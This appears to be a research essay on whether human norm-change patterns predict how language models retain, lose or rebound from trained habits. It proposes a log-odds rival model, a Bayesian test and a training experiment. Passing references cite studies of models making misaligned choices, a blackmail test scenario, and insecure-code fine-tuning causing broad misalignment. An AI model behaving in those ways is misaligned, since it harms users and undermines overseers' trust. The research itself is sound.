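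An equation from Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, makes the problem concrete. Suppose that the effect of a norm on behaviour is

$$b + gW$$

where $W$ is 1 if other people are watching and 0 if they are not. If $b = 0.2$ and $g = 0.6$ in people, the effect is 0.8 in public and 0.2 in private. To apply this to a model, a researcher needs the model's own value of $g$. She could train the norm into some copies of the model, vary whether the prompt mentions an observer, and compare the results. But then she would have measured the norm's effect on the model directly, and the human numbers would be redundant.

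Steel replied that researchers need to compare the two mechanisms only at stages where they could differ in ways that affect the outcome. The best choice is a late stage through which every influence must pass, because any important earlier difference will show up there. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not deliberately feed it to people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break it down. Mice neutralise it very effectively at a late step, but rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

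The same method could be applied to reinterpretation. Models are most likely to differ from people at the stage where a reason influences a choice, because a model might learn to repeat a reason that has no effect on what it does. Suppose developers train a model to criticise dull wedding speeches and to give the reason that the speaker can still improve them. A researcher then tells it that the wedding was yesterday. If the reason affects its choice, its criticism should soften more than that of a copy trained on the same criticism without reasons. In a similar test for people, researchers would tell chili eaters that one kind of pepper injures the mouth after all, and ask whether they still enjoy the burn.

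Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works as well for forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was whether the poison or a hepatitis virus had caused it. An untried intervention has no effects to study yet. Data from a region without mosquito nets, for example, cannot show whether people there would sleep under them or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes.

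The circularity problem is worse for language models than for Steel's examples, because language models are easier to study than humans. Human evidence could still help where experiments are too expensive to run, as with RL on the largest models. Even then, researchers can experiment on small models, which have much the same learning rule and kind of training data as large ones. Human evidence is useful only if it predicts something that those experiments don't.

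### A rival that uses no human evidence

A simple rival to the analogy says that the outcome depends on how likely the base model was to perform the act, how strong each later influence was and how recently it came. One version for $n$ later stages is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{\,n-k} d_k$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of the act and $d_k$ is the dose at stage $k$, measured as the log-odds that the stage would add by itself. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older stages count for less.

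Suppose that a base model praises dull speeches 30% of the time, SFT on frank examples has a dose of −2, and RL that rewards praise has a dose of 3. If SFT comes first and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new log-odds are $-0.85 - 1 + 3 = 1.15$, so the model praises about 76% of dull speeches. If RL comes first, it praises only about 21%. The formula can predict results only if researchers estimate the doses and $\lambda$ from other training runs, because otherwise they could choose values afterwards to fit any result.

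The rival fits some existing results better than others. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, so the rival in its simplest form predicts that post-training shifted every model's log-odds equally. The ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 34% when it was told to be helpful, honest and harmless. An equal shift would take the model that saw documents about good AIs throughout base training from 9% to about 6%, and the measured rate was 9%. It would take the model that saw documents about bad AIs throughout from 51% to about 40%, but the measured rate was 21%. Discounting older stages would not fix this error, because the prediction would still be at least 34%. None of the human cases predicts this result either, so the rival's failure here does not support the analogy.

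Liu and colleagues found another result that is hard to reconcile with the rival explanation. Among models that ended up politically neutral after two stages, those that had also started neutral switched sides on 58% of questions when a prompt told them to. Those that had started with a clear leaning switched on only 5–7%, so models with similar final scores differed greatly in stability. This may be weaker evidence against the rival explanation than it seems, because a model that firmly gives the Democratic answer to half the questions and the Republican answer to the rest would also count as neutral. The high log-odds of each separate answer could then explain its stability.

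Some more sophisticated predictors also use no human evidence. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how fine-tuning a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, using 66 values from the lists of traits that developers aim for. Predictions based on the model's internal activity while it applied a value were significantly better than predictions based on written descriptions of the values. The comparison with people therefore has to add to what researchers can learn by looking inside the model, as well as outperform a simple formula.

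### What the human cases predict

The table translates five human patterns into predictions about models and compares them with the rival's.

| Human pattern | Prediction for a model | Rival's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A norm prevails but the opposing feeling leaves a residue | The losing habit remains easier to bring back | The same |
| Old behaviour returns when enforcement ends | The old habit returns during further training that no longer rewards the new one | The same |
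| Reinterpretation lasts longer than punishment | Training with reasons lasts longer than training on behaviour alone | No difference at equal dose |
| Some contents resist change more than others | The contents that people find hard to change are also hard to change in models | No difference at equal dose and starting odds |
| A norm that depends on coordination collapses suddenly | None for a single model | None |

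Several experiments have found residue or rebound in models, but this does little to support the analogy because the rival implies both. Residue occurs because the starting odds and the older doses stay in the sum, and rebound occurs because older stages are discounted. In the example, further training on translation would have a dose of zero for speeches but would make both SFT and RL older, so praise would fall from 76% to about 54%, closer to the base model's 30%.

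The prediction that some contents resist change is more useful, provided that researchers name those contents in advance. Wolf's marriages suggest that sexual aversion is hard to change, while the chili eaters suggest that tastes in food are easier. A test on models would have to use their advice or opinions on such subjects, with matching starting odds and doses. In one experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, the same RL run made answers 20 points more supportive on climate change, 11 points on immigration and only 5 points on abortion. The training data did not contain equally strong signals about each topic, so the small shift on abortion does not show that those opinions are especially resistant. The experiments by Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions. How much their models exaggerated a majority depended more on the training path than on whether the questions divided people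 by party, education or religion. This counts against large differences between contents, although all three kinds of question concern opinions.

Even a match between people and models could arise only because the models imitate people described in their training text. Novels, diaries and advice columns describe people who cannot stop loving someone, which could make a model's answers about love hard to change. A researcher could check this by training small models on invented text in which people change whom they love overnight but never change their favourite food. If the models' answers about food are then harder to change than their answers about love, the resemblance to real people comes from the text and not from a shared cause.

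Foot binding could end quickly because each family was waiting for the others to stop. Training a single model involves no such coordination, so a sudden change in its behaviour during training would not be evidence for the analogy. A group of AI agents that respond to one another might change quickly for a similar reason, but that would be a comparison between two populations.

### How much a successful prediction should count

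Bayes' theorem shows how much an observation should change our confidence in the analogy. If $A$ is the analogy, $R$ the rival and $E$ the observation, then

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(R)\,P(E \mid R)}$$

Suppose that we start by giving the analogy a probability of 30% and the rival 70%. The analogy predicts residue with a probability of 80%, and the rival predicts it with a probability of 70%. If an experiment finds residue, the analogy's probability becomes

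$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 33\%$$

Now suppose that the analogy gives an 80% chance that training with reasons will last longer, and the rival gives only 20%. If it does last longer, the result is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

Finding that training with reasons lasts longer would affect the analogy's probability as much as more than ten independent observations like the finding of residue. This test is also riskier for the analogy, because the probability would fall to about 10% if training with reasons does not last longer, but only to 22% if no residue is found.

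The starting probability of 30% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that one of the two theories is right. A result that is unlikely under both, such as the low misalignment of the model that had read about bad AIs, may barely change their relative probabilities while giving us a reason to look for a third theory. Researchers should also write down the percentages before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one's favourite theory had predicted it.

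### Training on reasons and training on behaviour

The question for people is whether they follow a norm longer when their view of the situation has changed than when they only fear a penalty. For models, the closest comparison is between training examples that show what to do and ones that also explain why.

Some experiments suggest that reasons and context affect how widely training generalises. Kutasov and colleagues' advice-giving examples trained the model far more efficiently than scenarios resembling the blackmail test, but they also put the model in a different role, so reasons may not account for all of the advantage. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did no broad harm when the user in the examples wanted the code for teaching, but teaching is an innocent purpose for writing the code, not a reason to adopt a norm.

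Liu and colleagues compared models that answered opinion questions directly with models that reasoned first. The models that reasoned first exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data much less, and their answers stayed close to the actual mix. They still learned the preferences, since they sided with a group more often when more of the data favoured it. The comparison measures how far training moved the models, but it does not show whether reasons made the change last longer.

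Tice and colleagues generated documents that explained why the AI in the story had avoided the other action. The documents about good AIs had a lasting effect, but none of the four main versions of the model was trained on the same stories without the explanations. The effect might therefore come from the explanations, the examples of good behaviour or both.

Explanations also make examples longer and more varied, and variety by itself seems to slow rebound, so a fair comparison would have to control for both. One group of models could learn from an act with a reason that supports it, a second from the same act with a reason of equal length taken from an unrelated example, and a third from the act alone. Researchers would train all three groups until they performed the act equally often, then train them on something else. If supporting reasons make behaviour last longer, the first group should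 keep it longest. If mismatched reasons work just as well, the benefit comes from length or variety.

### An experiment to test the analogy

One experiment could test most of these predictions together. It would use 18 pairs of incompatible habits, such as praising versus criticising a friend's work, or following an expert versus trusting one's own results. Researchers would choose pairs in which the base model is about equally likely to show either habit.

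The experiment would start with human volunteers. Some would learn a habit by instruction and then earn money for the opposite one, while others would earn money for a habit first and then be instructed to do the opposite. For each pair and each order, the researchers would record how strongly the first habit persisted, giving a resistance score $h$ before anyone examines a model.

The models would then learn one habit through documents, SFT or RL, and the opposite habit through one of the other two, which gives six sequences. The later training would come in three doses. Researchers would set these in advance by finding how much data moves a fresh copy of the model by 1, 2 or 4 log-odds units. Eighteen pairs, six sequences and three doses require 324 runs. Repeating the sequences that end in SFT, with reasons added to the examples, brings the total to 432. In the comparison with humans,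 instruction would correspond to both SFT and documents, and payment to RL. The human scores therefore can't be used to predict the results of sequences that combine documents with SFT, but those runs still help to estimate the rival's $\lambda$.

The researchers would measure all five kinds of prevailing:

- For the trained situation, they would count how often each habit appears in new wordings of the training questions. Tice and colleagues averaged their results over eight versions of each prompt, which reduces the influence of accidental wording.
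- For new situations, they would use different tasks that call for the same choice. If another model judges the answers, people should check a sample. Bhatia and colleagues did this with 100 answers and found 92% agreement.
- For persistence, they would repeat the tests after training on 10,000 unrelated examples.
- For residue, they would count the examples needed to bring back the first habit, and compare this with a copy that had never learned it.
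- For internal representation, they would train a probe on copies that had learned only one of the habits, and use it to see which habit the internal activity of the other models resembles before they answer.

The rival would make its predictions from starting odds, dose and recency, with a separate discount for each training method, since SFT and DPO are known to treat earlier preferences differently. The analogy would add one term:

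$$\text{predicted log-odds} = \text{rival's prediction} + \kappa h$$

The researchers would estimate $\kappa$ and the rival's numbers from 12 of the pairs, then predict the results for the other six. Suppose that in one of those six, 70% of answers still show the first habit after the unrelated training. If the rival predicted 50% and the version with human scores predicted 62%, the squared error falls from 0.04 to about 0.006.

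An improvement like this could be luck, so the researchers would also shuffle the human scores among the six held-out pairs, which can be done in 720 ways. The result would support the analogy only if the real scores predict better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. With only two held-out pairs, the right order would come up by chance half the time. The researchers should also choose one of the five measures as the main one in advance, because testing all five makes a lucky result more likely.

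The experiment does not escape the extrapolator's circle for the habits it covers because, as Khosrowi points out, an experiment in the target (here, AI training) reveals the effect directly and makes the source (human conflicts) redundant. It would still be useful if human scores improved predictions for held-out habits, since they might then also help predict the results of training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Starting from an existing base model would keep each run cheap, but would test pretraining only through the starting odds. Testing the effect of when the model sees documents during pretraining would require a smaller set of models trained from scratch.

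### Results that would refute the analogy

The clearest refutation would be that human scores predict the held-out results no better than shuffled scores, provided the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect. If even the amount of training failed to predict the models' behaviour, the likely explanation would be noise or a poor measure. Repeating some runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

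A negative value of $\kappa$ would be worse for the analogy than a value near zero, because habits that are harder for people to change would tend to be easier to change in models, and predictions based on human evidence would tend to be backwards. Whatever the value of $\kappa$, the prediction about reinterpretation would fail if models trained with supporting reasons lost the new habit as quickly as models trained on behaviour alone.

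The human scores might also improve on the rival but add nothing to a predictor that uses the model's internal activity, as *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* does. The resemblance between people and models would then be real, but developers with access to the model would have no use for it. If the scores stopped working for models trained on invented text, the claim of a shared cause would be false, but the scores could still be useful for ordinary models, all of which learn from what people have written.

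Success on one measure would support the analogy only for that measure. If human scores predicted which habits persist but not which ones carry over to new situations, a developer could use them to decide which habits to check again after further training, but not to predict whether a model trained to be frank about wedding speeches would also be frank about budgets.
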